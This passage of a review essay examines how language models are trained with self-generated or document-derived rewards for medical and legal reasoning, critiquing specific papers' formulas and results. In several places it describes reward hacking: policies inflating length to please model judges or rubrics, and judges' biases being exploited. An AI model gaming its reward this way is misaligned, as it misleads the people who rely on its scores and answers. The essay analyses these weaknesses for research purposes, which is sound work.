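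The documents weren't enough by themselves, either. The average reached only 63.2% when the proposer stayed frozen after the warm start, even though its questions came from the same reports. The choice of practice questions therefore matters about as much as the source of the answers.

### Searching for evidence

*RSIMed* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a patient's record and looks for relevant documents. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified data on admissions to one American academic hospital. The researchers selected admissions involving rare diseases by matching the hospital's diagnosis codes to Orphanet, a rare-disease database.

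A frozen copy of the base model reads an admission from the training set, without the recorded diagnosis, and writes ten search queries. It retrieves 16 passages per query from a database of 57 million entries, mostly from PubMed abstracts and Wikipedia, and uses them to write a question and a reference answer. It also receives the policy's success rate on similar questions and tries to write questions that the policy will solve half the time.

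A validator, another frozen copy, retrieves three new passages and rejects the question if they directly contradict the answer. If the evidence is inconclusive, the question stays in. The policy then answers without any passages, and its reward is

r = 0.20 × exact match + 0.10 × same disease + 0.05 × same level of detail + 0.25 × answer grade / 5 + 0.15 × reasoning grade / 5 + 0.20 × answer in a box + 0.05 × text similarity

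A third frozen copy judges whether the disease and level of detail match and gives both grades, so its judgments account for 55% of the reward's weight. A wrong boxed answer receives at least 0.28 because the lowest grade is 1. This minimum does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B on 2,452 other admissions from the same hospital. For the two runs that later collapsed, it gives their peak accuracy.

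| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.4% |
| Generated questions, no warm start | 35.0% |
| Warm start on labelled admissions | 42.1% |
| Warm start, then a fixed set of generated questions | 44.1% |
| Warm start, then labelled admissions | 46.3% |
| Warm start, then RSIMed | 51.6% |

RSIMed beat training on the labelled admissions alone by 5.3 points. The run on labelled admissions later fell to 13.3%, and the run on fixed questions fell to 35.9%. Dai and colleagues attribute both declines to a lack of variety in the two sets. Reward hacking is another possible cause, since a model judge supplied much of the reward.

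The documents seem to contain information that the model lacks. The untrained model answered 78.7% of its own short-answer questions correctly, and 90.1% when it could read the passages behind them. Some of that gain was guaranteed, because the answers had come from those passages. Searching at test time did not replace training, though. The untrained model's accuracy in diagnosing the test patients was 32.9% with retrieved passages and 33.2% without them.

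But RSIMed still uses labels. Its warm start trained the policy to reason towards recorded diagnoses, and labelled admissions stayed in the training pool. In a random sample of 200 accepted tasks, 53 were labelled admissions. Without the warm start, generated questions added only 1.6 points, so the large gain depends on combining the two. That was still more than the same policy gained from questions written by any of four outside models, including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's questions were often too easy, and the policy answered most of them correctly every time.

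The gains also carried over only weakly to other medical work. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, the untrained model scored 0.291 and the version without a warm start scored 0.303. The full RSIMed model, which diagnosed best on the hospital's records, scored 0.280, slightly less than the untrained model.

### When evidence only supports a vote

*MedZERO* (2026) uses no labelled questions at all. An examiner model invents a medical question and a set of options. A reasoner answers in its own words without seeing the options, and it can search the web and PrimeKG, a public collection of linked biomedical facts. Another model maps each answer to an option. The reward for a rollout is

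r = (1 if its option won the majority vote, otherwise 0) + β × (how well the retrieved evidence supports its reasoning)

The vote still determines which answer is treated as correct. If a search returns a page with the old methadone factor, most rollouts might use it and earn the reward for agreement, and the page would also support their reasoning. The second term should discourage unsupported claims, but a rollout can support each step with a real source and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

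MedZERO raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy across six scores from 34.9% to about 53%, compared with 43.7% for Agent0, the best competing method. (The paper reports 53.6%, but its six scores average 53.1%.) Most of that lead comes from MedBrowseComp, a test of 50 questions that require searching, where MedZERO scored 46% and Agent0 4%. Without that test, MedZERO averages 54.5% and Agent0 51.6%.

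The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 12.9% to 35.6%, but it started low. On PubMedQA, where questions have three possible answers, training raised its score from 17.6% to 33.5%, which is about the level of guessing. The untrained model had probably been writing answers that the mapping model couldn't match to an option. Search tools don't explain the whole improvement, because on the five scores other than MedBrowseComp, the untrained model averaged 22.2% with the same tools and the trained model averaged 33.5%. Taking web search away from the trained model raised its average to 38.3%, which suggests that what it found online was often unhelpful.

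MedZERO also adds facts written by the examiner to the collection that the reasoner searches. It keeps only the facts attached to questions on which 30% to 80% of the mapped answers agreed. This filter measures difficulty and doesn't check whether a fact is true. Adding the 2,599 selected facts raised the average test score from 26.5% to 33.5%. But some of the evidence in later rounds then comes from the model itself, so the collection loses some of the independence that made documents attractive. *MedZERO* acknowledges that errors in these facts could persist.

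The table separates what experts had already supplied to each system from what a model supplied.

| System | From experts' earlier work | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| CasePlay | Findings, diagnoses, treatments and outcomes in case reports | Questions, answer keys, quality grades and the warm-start examples |
| RSIMed | Recorded diagnoses, abstracts and textbooks | Questions, answer keys, validation and most of the grading |
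| MedZERO | Linked biomedical facts and some web pages | Questions, options, the winning answer, the support score and some of the stored facts |

### Could the patient's recovery be the reward?

Hospital records also show what happened to the patient. A patient's survival after a treatment the policy recommends could serve as a reward that no expert has to assign, but it is hard to use, as Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They study sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which doctors repeatedly adjust intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

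A three-day stay with a decision every four hours involves 18 decisions but only one outcome, which comes at the end. If the patient survives, a simple reward gives equal credit to all 18 decisions, including any that did harm. When training a language model, that credit also has to be spread over every token the model used to express each decision.

The record also shows the outcome only for the treatment that the patient received. If eight rollouts recommend eight different combinations of fluids and drugs, the outcome is known for at most one of them, so GRPO can't compare their outcomes.

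Even when the outcome is known, severity confounds it. Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Suppose a strong treatment reduces deaths among both moderately and severely ill patients:

| Patients | Strong treatment | Weaker treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 8% of 50 die | 10% of 450 die |
| Severely ill | 40% of 450 die | 50% of 50 die |
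| All | 36.8% of 500 die | 14% of 500 die |

The treatment helps both groups, yet patients who got it died more than twice as often overall. A policy rewarded for survival without regard to severity would learn to avoid the treatment. Comparing patients of similar severity solves this here because the table records severity perfectly. On a real ward, a doctor might choose the stronger treatment because the patient looks grey and confused, which the data might not include.

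Pei and colleagues train a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They use outcomes only to train a separate numerical model, the critic, which also learns from 20 recorded variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. At each decision, the language model proposes several treatments and the critic helps choose among them.

This limits how far the system can depart from ordinary practice. If the language model gives a treatment a 1% probability and makes eight proposals, the treatment has less than an 8% chance of being among them, however highly the critic rates it. The limit is useful because a critic's estimates are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

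On held-out patients from MIMIC-III, an older collection of intensive-care records, the system's estimated value exceeded that of the clinicians' policy by 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). The estimate combines a model of outcomes with a reweighting of past cases. Nobody treated a patient according to the system's choices, and if clinicians chose a treatment for a reason the records leave out, reweighting can't correct for it. The result is a good argument for using outcomes to choose among a model's proposals, but it doesn't test outcomes as a reward for a language model.

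### Somebody already paid the experts

These systems arguably don't replace expert labour at all. A physician examined the woman with abdominal pain, ordered the biopsies, followed her treatment and wrote the report, which is much more work than marking an answer on an exam question. The report is "unlabelled" only in the sense that nobody formatted its diagnosis as a training label.

I think the objection is right about where the knowledge comes from, but the practical advantage remains. Doctors write reports and notes for other reasons, so training on them requires no extra expert work, and new ones keep appearing. They can also contain details that an exam answer key lacks, such as a relapse at a lower dose. They save less expert time when experts have to check the questions a model makes from them, and none where few documents exist, as with a new disease or a hospital's unwritten local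 practice.

### Errors in the documents

Doctors tend to publish case reports about unusual patients, a bias that *CasePlay* acknowledges. A model trained on these reports may predict rare diseases too often. The tests might not reveal this, because LiveClin, where CasePlay gained most, also draws on published case reports. Reports of treatments have a similar bias towards success. If ten doctors try adalimumab for the same rare condition and it works for two, those two are probably the most likely to write about it.

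Guidelines go out of date, and a large database can contain both the old version and the new one. A search for the methadone conversion factor might return three passages that predate the change, and RSIMed's validator would have no evidence against the old answer. If the passages disagreed, the validator might treat the evidence as inconclusive and would still keep the question. Dating the passages and preferring recent ones would help, although older textbooks are still right about most anatomy.

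Model-written questions introduce further errors. GPT-5.5 checked a sample of RSIMed's accepted questions against newly retrieved references. Excluding those it was unsure about, it judged 84.1% of the generated questions valid, so by its estimate roughly one in six had a wrong answer or another serious fault.

A wrong answer key from a document may still do less damage than a wrong majority vote, because it isn't always the most common mistake of the model being trained. This advantage shrinks when the model learned the document's outdated rule in pretraining, or when a copy of the model writes the key and misreads the passage as the model would.

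Patient records also contain errors. Doctors copy old notes forward, so a suspected diagnosis can stay in the chart after a test has ruled it out. The diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV come from billing, and hospitals may code the same condition differently. Dai and colleagues trained and tested on admissions to the same hospital, so a policy that learned that hospital's coding practices would score higher without getting better at diagnosis.

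## Can a model grade its own open-ended medical advice?

When a parent asks about a child's fever, no patient record or answer key contains a single correct reply. Voting doesn't help either, because every reply is worded differently. The training program has to score the text of each reply, either by counting features of it or by having a model judge it.

### Counting words and full stops

Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, use about the simplest reward possible. They wanted a small model, which a hospital could run on its own hardware, to give longer and better organised explanations. If an answer has n words and u of them are different, its reward is

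r = min(n / 50, 1) + u / n + 0.3 (if it has punctuation) − 0.3 (if n is below 5)

with a minimum of 0.01. "Take aspirin and go home." has five words, all different, so it scores 0.1 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.4. That is already above the maximum of about 1.3 that the paper states. The formula's real maximum is 2.3, for fifty different words and a full stop. "Take arsenic and go home." also scores 1.4.

Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with PPO for about 170 updates of four prompts each. On 100 new prompts, the average answer grew from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences, and a measure of word variety rose from 0.42 to 0.55. On five sample prompts, about a headache, insulin, fever, chest pain and the signs of a stroke, the trained model's answers were better organised and included more about when to seek emergency care.

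Clearer warnings could help patients, but nobody measured whether the answers were correct or safe. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't account for either. Their claim that training preserved the medical content is based on those five pairs of answers.

The rewards recorded during training are also hard to reconcile with the printed formula. The average reward was mostly around 0.5 and sometimes fell to 0.01. Under the formula, any answer of five words or more gets at least 0.28, a typical answer from the untrained model would get about 1.4, and only a blank answer gets 0.01. Either many of the answers were blank, or the code used a different formula.

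### Comparing its own answers

A model acting as judge can at least respond to what an answer means. In 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* had a model grade each of its own answers and then trained it to prefer the higher-graded ones. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning on Open-Domain*, replace the grades with comparisons, because choosing the better of two answers is easier than giving one a mark out of ten. (Their method is called SERL, but it is unrelated to Fang and colleagues' SeRL.)

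The policy writes four answers to a question, which makes six pairs. It compares each pair four times, twice in each order, giving 24 verdicts. In the basic version, an answer's reward is the number of verdicts it wins divided by 24. If four answers about a fever win 10, 8, 5 and 1 verdicts, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.18, +0.59, −0.29 and −1.47.

Each verdict also earns a reward: +1 if it favours the answer with the better overall record and −1 if it favours the other. This is majority voting applied to judging, and it has the same weakness. If the model usually prefers a confident reply with the wrong dose, this reward trains it to prefer that reply every time.

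On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general questions, SERL raised Qwen3-8B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 52.4% to 59.9%. With a reward based on confidence, the rate was 52.1%. The 2024 self-rewarding method scored 51.3%, but Ou and colleagues had removed its supervised first stage to keep outside labels out of the comparison.

The tests covered general questions, news summaries and stories, but nothing medical. Language models judged the results. Two OpenAI models gave similar verdicts on the summaries, which makes it less likely that those verdicts reflect one judge's bias, but both models could share the same bias.

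### Grading against a list of criteria

A rubric tells the judge what to look for. Here is an invented one for the question about a feverish child:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | +8 |
| Gives a paracetamol dose based on weight | +6 |
| Recommends fluids | +4 |
| Is easy to read | +2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −9 |

(Doctors avoid aspirin for feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver.) The judge decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is

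S = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

A readable reply that mentions urgent care and fluids scores 14/20, or 0.70. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores 5/20, or 0.25.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, scores replies against criteria written by 262 physicians. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, so each conversation has about ten of its own. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets. A subset, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 of the most difficult conversations.

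The judge's verdicts are far from perfect. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared several models' verdicts with physicians' on whether replies met particular criteria. They used macro F1, which averages performance on "met" and "not met" so that a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, Qwen3-32B 0.670 and Qwen3-8B 0.627.

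Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the physicians. This is why Qwen3-32B, after training, could score above the physicians' weighted average on two HealthBench themes, global health and responding under uncertainty.

Weaker judges also tend to give higher scores. When Qwen3-32B answered the HealthBench Hard questions, GPT-4.1 scored its replies at 0.147, the large Chinese model Kimi-K2 at 0.250, and Qwen3-32B itself at 0.288. GRPO cancels out inflation that is equal across all replies, but inflating some scores more than others changes what the policy learns.

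### Who writes the criteria?

Physicians wrote about ten criteria for each HealthBench conversation, and doing the same for every training question would be expensive. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write them from a reference answer instead. The model sorts them into four types:

- essential facts or safety checks
- important reasoning
- optional extras
- pitfalls, meaning common mistakes

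It gives each one a weight. The prompt includes a warning that the reference answer may be incomplete, but a model that relies on that answer could still leave out a danger the answer doesn't mention. Someone also has to supply the reference answer.

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to extend physicians' criteria to new conversations. Their system, ORBIT, stores the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset, along with their criteria. For each new medical dialogue, it finds similar conversations and criteria, which a language model uses as examples to write new criteria. The system then drops criteria that the model being trained nearly always meets, and dialogues that are too easy or too hard.

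In ORBIT, a general-purpose model judges the replies, and the reward is the sum of the points, which can be negative. Ye, Yue and colleagues instead set negative scores to zero. In the fever example, a hard-to-read reply that recommends fluids and aspirin would have 4 − 9 = −5 points. ORBIT would give it a lower reward than a reply that meets no criteria, which would get zero. With the zero floor, both replies would get zero, so training couldn't favour the useless reply over the dangerous one.

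ORBIT raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on HealthBench Hard from 7.0 to 27.5 out of 100 with about 2,000 dialogues. With 28,000 dialogues, the model scored 37.3, compared with 13.2 for GPT-4.1 and 46.2 for GPT-5. The table breaks the improvement down by type of criterion.

| Type of criterion | Untrained | 2,000 dialogues | 28,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
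| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |

Completeness rose by 48 points and accuracy by 14, while communication got worse. The model mostly learned to include more of what physicians wanted to see, so its total score of 37.3 doesn't mean its medical knowledge improved fivefold. Those additions can still matter a great deal to a patient, and the score for emergency referrals rose from 9.3 to 51.6.

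Other systems try to make the criteria easier to produce or more reliable. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate list for each question with general criteria that work for many questions, and reports results competitive with training on human-written lists. *ConRub-Med* (2026) has several models write criteria independently and looks for the ones they share. This should remove odd criteria that only one model writes, but if every model omits the danger of aspirin, the shared list will omit it too. The paper also cites RubricBench, a test that found a persistent gap between experts' criteria and models' criteria.

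With the reward model that Jin and colleagues trained on model-graded answers, no judge has to go through a list of criteria during reinforcement learning. The reward model learns to rank a good, a medium and a poor answer to each question on each dimension of quality, such as the safety of a drug dose. For each pair, the training loss is L = log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. An extra penalty is supposed to keep the gaps from becoming extreme:

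penalty = (L for good and poor − L for good and medium − L for medium and poor)²

As printed, the penalty does the reverse and pushes the scores further apart, because it falls from 0.25 when neighbouring answers are 1 point apart to 0.009 when they are 3 points apart. This may do little harm, since GRPO rescales rewards, but it casts doubt on the paper's explanation of why the method works.

### When the policy is its own examiner

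Ye, Yue and colleagues had Qwen3-32B grade its own replies against physicians' criteria during training. They used the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset. For each conversation, the model wrote four replies and judged each reply on an average of 11 criteria, giving about 44 verdicts. The table shows its scores on HealthBench Hard, as graded by GPT-4.1.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
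| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with itself as judge, grading temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Trained with itself as judge, grading temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 0.462 |

The policy improved far more than one might have expected from its generous grading, and its judging didn't get worse. In the run with the frozen judge, the policy's own agreement with physicians went from 0.670 to 0.675, and in the self-judged run it rose as the replies grew longer. Ye, Yue and colleagues see a virtuous circle, in which better judging produces better rewards.

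The evidence that a changing judge beats a frozen one is weaker. The two self-judged runs differed only in how randomly the judge picked its words, which had almost no effect on its accuracy in a separate test. Their scores still differed by 0.014, so some of the 0.04 to 0.054 advantage over the frozen judge could be chance. The practical advantage of self-judging is clearer. It needed half as many processors, and each step took 25% to 35% less time.

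Training ran for more than 1,200 steps without the collapse that majority voting often causes. One likely reason is that the policy couldn't change the criteria. If it gave every patient the same reply, it would fail most of the lists of criteria, much as a model that always answers B would score poorly against fixed labels.

The physicians' lists were also more useful than example replies. HealthBench supplies an ideal reply for most conversations, and Ye, Yue and colleagues trained the model to imitate these. Its score on HealthBench Hard fell from 0.199 to almost zero, with Kimi-K2 as judge and the model's reasoning mode off. Reinforcement learning still worked when they had a model write new conversations and criteria, but not as well as with the physicians' material.

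Adding 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training data improved the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, but made Qwen3-32B worse. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.354 to 0.380, as judged by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's training broke down after about 600 steps, when the model began repeating itself.

### How closely the training resembles the test

A model can score well on HealthBench by giving better advice or by learning what HealthBench rewards. The second is more likely if training and testing use the same judge or the same style of criteria.

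| System | Training criteria | Training judge | Hard score before | Hard score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORBIT, Qwen3-4B | A model's, based on HealthBench examples | A general-purpose model | 7.0 | 37.3 |
| Self-judged Qwen3-32B | HealthBench physicians' | The policy | 14.7 | 50.0 |
| Jin and colleagues' Qwen3-32B | A model's, based on medical standards | A reward model trained on a stronger model's grades | About 24 | 44.7 |

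The self-judged model was trained on its own grades and tested with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so it couldn't have learned GPT-4.1's grading tendencies directly. The training and test criteria are more closely linked, because physicians on the same project wrote both and probably asked for similar things in similar words. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning those patterns.

Wang, Liu and colleagues kept HealthBench's Hard conversations out of ORBIT's examples and filtered out close matches. This is good protection against copying, though the examples still came from HealthBench. They also report analyses suggesting that the model learned criteria suited to each case rather than one judge's preferences or stock phrases. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses training data even closer to its test data, splitting HealthBench at random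 into 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing.

Jin and colleagues used the most independent questions and criteria, but a model like GPT-4 graded the answers that trained their reward model, and HealthBench's standard judge is GPT-4.1. Any preference the two OpenAI models share would affect both the reward model's training and the HealthBench scores.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Jin and colleagues describe 44.7 as an 85% improvement, which implies that Qwen3-32B started at about 24. Ye, Yue and colleagues measured 14.7 for a model of the same name. A different judge or settings could easily produce a gap of that size, since Qwen3-32B's score ranged from 14.7 to 28.8 depending on the judge.

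### Longer answers and other weaknesses of judges

Model judges often rate longer answers higher. Ou and colleagues therefore count a comparison only if the two answers are within about 20% of each other's length, and they give a shorter winner extra credit. When they removed this rule, the average summary passed 1,000 tokens within a few updates, whereas it had stayed around 600 with the rule. When they stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge developed a bias toward the second one, and the AlpacaEval win rate ended at 54.0% instead of 59.9%.

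Rubrics can still reward length, even though they check for specific content such as advice on fluids, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria ask for something to be present and only 22.5% for something to be absent. A reply that lists twenty possible warning signs will therefore tend to score higher than one that lists only the three that matter.

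The training runs fit this explanation. In Ye, Yue and colleagues' experiments, replies grew until they hit the length limit and became less concise and readable. ORBIT's communication score fell by 15 points. A worried parent may not read to the end of a long reply, so poor communication is a medical problem too. An obvious remedy would be to give more points for brevity or for leaving out irrelevant warnings.

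A list of criteria also can't catch an error that its writer didn't foresee. If a reply to the parent includes a made-up drug interaction, none of the five criteria in the example covers it, so the reply loses no points. HealthBench's accuracy criteria reduce this problem for mistakes that physicians expected. To catch other mistakes, the judge would need medical knowledge, and even GPT-5 missed many errors that experts saw in Cecil and Freedman's study.

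Some evidence, including the 1,200 steps without collapse, suggests that rubrics make judging more stable. It is less clear how much they improve a judge's accuracy. The weak medical judge that Gupta and Joshi describe was using a rubric, and it still gave more undeserved credit as training went on. A more direct test would have one model judge the same replies with and without a rubric, and have physicians check both sets of verdicts.

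### MedGR2 and the radiologists' reports

Another approach trains a reward model on examples of good and bad writing. Zhi, Guo and Li (2025), in *MedGR2*, work with questions about medical images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash writes questions and answers about each image, and a reward model filters them. The reward model learns from four grades of text:

| Text | Grade |
|---|---|
| A radiologist's original report | 10 |
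| The same report with some words replaced by synonyms | 6 |
| A report with phrases deleted at random | 0 |
| An irrelevant or invented response | −6 |

Radiologists wrote the reports in the top grade, so the reward still depends on expert work, although nobody had to label anything new. The reward model's training also started with 2,000 preferences from GPT-4o. The grades mostly train it to distinguish intact reports from damaged ones. Placing a tumour in the wrong lung in an otherwise fluent report is more dangerous than leaving out a phrase, and only the last grade might include such an error.

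The policy then trains with GRPO on

r = 0.8 × reward model's score + 0.2 × (1 if the answer matches Gemini's, otherwise 0)

If the score runs from −6 to 10, as the paper states, and the program doesn't rescale it first, a matching answer is worth as much as a quarter of a point on that scale. The policy could then gain more by sounding slightly more like a radiologist than by getting the answer right.

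Zhi and colleagues report 87.45% accuracy on OmniMedVQA, a large set of questions about medical images, compared with 81.32% for training on the reference answers. Both figures need checking, because the model trained on reference answers has the same scores on six of the eight image types as a smaller model in the row above it in the table.

MedGR2's reported overall score is 87.45%, but its eight individual scores average 79.5%. For Med-R1, an earlier system in the same table, the overall score is the plain average of its eight scores, 72.57%. A weighted average could explain the difference, but MRI makes up 42.8% of the training data, and MedGR2 scores only 65.0% on it. On plain averages, MedGR2 leads Med-R1 by about 7 points instead of 15.

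Filtering the generated examples by reward looks useful. Training on the 2,000 with the highest rewards gave 84.6% accuracy, more than training on 11,000 unfiltered ones.

### Clinical-R1 and the shape of an explanation

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, reward the form of the reasoning. The model has to write its analysis in one section, with first impressions separate from careful checking, and its conclusion in another. The reward is

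r = 10 × (1 if the answer is correct) + format + 0.5 × consistency

The format term gives 1 point for including the required sections, plus 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency term is the share of relevant tokens, which discourages the model from drifting into another language. The maximum total is 12 points, 10 of which come from MedQA's official answers. Only the other 2 points need no human annotation, although Gu and colleagues say the method needs none.

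Those two points can still matter a great deal because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all five rollouts for a question are correct and well formatted, but only three refer back to the analysis. Their rewards are 12, 12, 12, 11.5 and 11.5, and their advantages are +0.82 for the first three and −1.22 for the other two. If all five are wrong, the rewards drop by 10 but the advantages stay the same, so training reinforces the wrong answers that refer back to the analysis.

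The method did better than training that rewarded correct answers and a simpler format. Both versions started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked answers.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | Clinical-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, accuracy | 41.95% | 51.07% | 53.07% |
| MedMCQA, accuracy | 46.78% | 48.86% | 58.10% |
| MedXpertQA, accuracy | 10.51% | 12.64% | 16.14% |
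| MedQA, unsupported claims per answer | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| MedMCQA, unsupported claims per answer | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MedXpertQA, unsupported claims per answer | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Clinical-R1 made fewer unsupported claims than the model trained with ordinary GRPO, but more than the untrained model on all three tests. It also made more accurate, relevant claims. On MedQA, these doubled from 6.38 to 12.95 per answer, so a smaller proportion of its claims were unsupported. But the lower proportion doesn't make an unsupported claim any safer for a patient to act on.

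Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5 did the counting, and Gu and colleagues say human evaluation is still necessary. In one of their examples of how the format can help, the models had to identify the risk factor responsible for lymphoma in a woman who had received radiation treatment for breast cancer years earlier. The model trained with ordinary GRPO chose the earlier cancer, while Clinical-R1 distinguished the disease from its treatment and correctly chose the radiation.

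## Do the findings carry over to law, finance and other professions?

Most of the evidence so far comes from medicine, but a law firm or a bank could use the same rewards. Whether they would work depends on four properties of the task. If answers are short and checkable, a program can count votes among the model's answers. Voting works better when the model's mistakes vary, because a mistake repeated across many answers often wins. A large body of reliable text can correct the model's errors. Where experts agree, there is a settled answer to reward.

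| Task | Short, checkable answer? | Do errors scatter? | Reliable unlabelled text? | Do experts agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the deadline for an appeal in a statute | Yes | No, models share outdated rules | Yes, if sorted by place and date | Usually |
| Calculating a profit margin from a financial report | Yes | Slips in arithmetic do, wrong definitions don't | Yes, audited accounts | Yes, once they fix the definition |
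| Predicting the product of a chemical reaction | Yes, a molecule | Partly | Yes, but failed reactions seldom reach print | Yes, after the experiment |
| Translating a contract | No | Partly | Yes, in widely used languages | On serious errors, less on wording |

The ratings are rough and can vary within a profession. Two lawyers will usually agree on whether a deadline has passed but may disagree on whether a driver took reasonable care.

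### Law: the courts wrote the labels

Suppose a state extends the time for an appeal from 14 days to 28. If a model learned mostly from older documents, seven of its eight rollouts may give 14 days, and majority voting then trains it away from the right answer. The right answer also depends on the state, since a neighbouring one may still allow 14 days. Preferring the newest text doesn't always help, because a dispute about events in 2023 may fall under the 2023 rules.

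The legal training studies avoid this problem by keeping an answer key. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, add a confidence term to a reward for correct answers:

r = format + correctness × σ(0.2 · ΔQ)

ΔQ is how much the model's average raw score for the tokens of its answer rises when it reasons first instead of answering directly. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts ΔQ to a number between 0 and 1. If correctness is 1, the second term is 0.73 when ΔQ is 5, 0.50 when ΔQ is 0 and 0.27 when ΔQ is −5. If correctness is 0, the term is 0 however confident the model is.

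Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained on 450 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, then with GRPO on 6,981 questions from Chinese criminal cases and the national judicial examination. The table's scores are percentages, and the average covers five tasks, including the two shown.

| Training | Predicting the sentence | Comparing similar cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Worked examples | 45.1 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
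| Worked examples, then GRPO without the confidence term | 56.2 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| Worked examples, then GRPO with the confidence term | 67.1 | 72.4 | 73.5 |

The confidence term added 3.0 points on average, but nearly three quarters of that came from predicting criminal sentences. The other four tasks gained about one point each on average. Experts also disagree most obviously about sentencing, since two judges can punish the same conduct differently. A score of 67.1% therefore measures how often the model matched one court's decision.

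ΔQ can also rise without the answer becoming any likelier, because the formula uses raw scores rather than probabilities. Reasoning that added the same amount to every token's score would raise ΔQ but leave all the probabilities unchanged. More reassuringly, in a separate check, an untrained Qwen2.5-32B model assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers when given reasoning from the model trained with the confidence term than when given reasoning from the model trained without it.

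The method of Dai, Xu and colleagues works without labelled preference data, but every reward still needs a correct answer. In *Unilaw-R1* (2025), a model judge assesses the logic and the cited provisions and checks the response against the expected legal outcome.

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) took its answers from court documents on a much larger scale. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2.73 million questions and answers from Chinese judicial documents, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and on about 36,000 examples of case law. This supervised stage raised the average score on ChJGBench, a test built from 3,462 real Chinese cases, from 64.1% to 76.7%, and reinforcement learning then brought it to 77.9%.

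The main reward in that second stage measured agreement with the known answers, and it added only 0.2 points by itself. Six other rewards needed no answer key and covered things such as format and whether a cited statute is real and fits the conclusion. Using all six at once gave 76.7%, no better than skipping reinforcement learning. The gain came from using them one at a time, dropping each when it stopped helping and returning to the best earlier version of the model. That procedure needs a labelled development set to detect when a reward has stopped helping.

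Checking that a statute exists is a good use of an automatic reward, because legal models are known to invent citations. A rollout can still pass this check by citing a real statute that doesn't apply. In both studies, court records supply the expert judgment that labels would otherwise provide, much as case reports supply physicians' knowledge.

### Could a program check the law itself?

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a reward that comes from the rules instead of from past answers. A language model would translate statutes into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language designed for law. A separate program would check the translation, and the result of that check would be the reward.

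The programming language Catala suits statutes because it lets programmers write a general rule and then its exceptions. If one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it reports a conflict, which shows a lawyer that the statute is ambiguous. Translating the rules for French family benefits into Catala exposed an error in the government's software.

The proposal separates questions about deadlines, taxes and eligibility, which a program can answer, from questions that need judgment. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but lawyers could argue about whether it covers a toy car. On questions like that, the checker would confirm only that an argument covers every required step and that the steps follow from one another. Arguments for opposite conclusions could both pass, so this reward couldn't teach a model which conclusion a court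 would accept.

Translating the law into code is the weak point, even for deadlines. In one experiment that Heydari and Leowald cite, GPT-4.1 turned French tax law into Catala code with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still contain the wrong rule. If the model writes 14 days where the statute sets 28, the types match and nothing conflicts. A lawyer would have to check each translated rule. This could still save a great deal of work, because each checked rule can be used in any number of cases until the legislature changes it. However, *Closing the Loop* presents a design, not a training study.

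### Finance: sums, advice and luck

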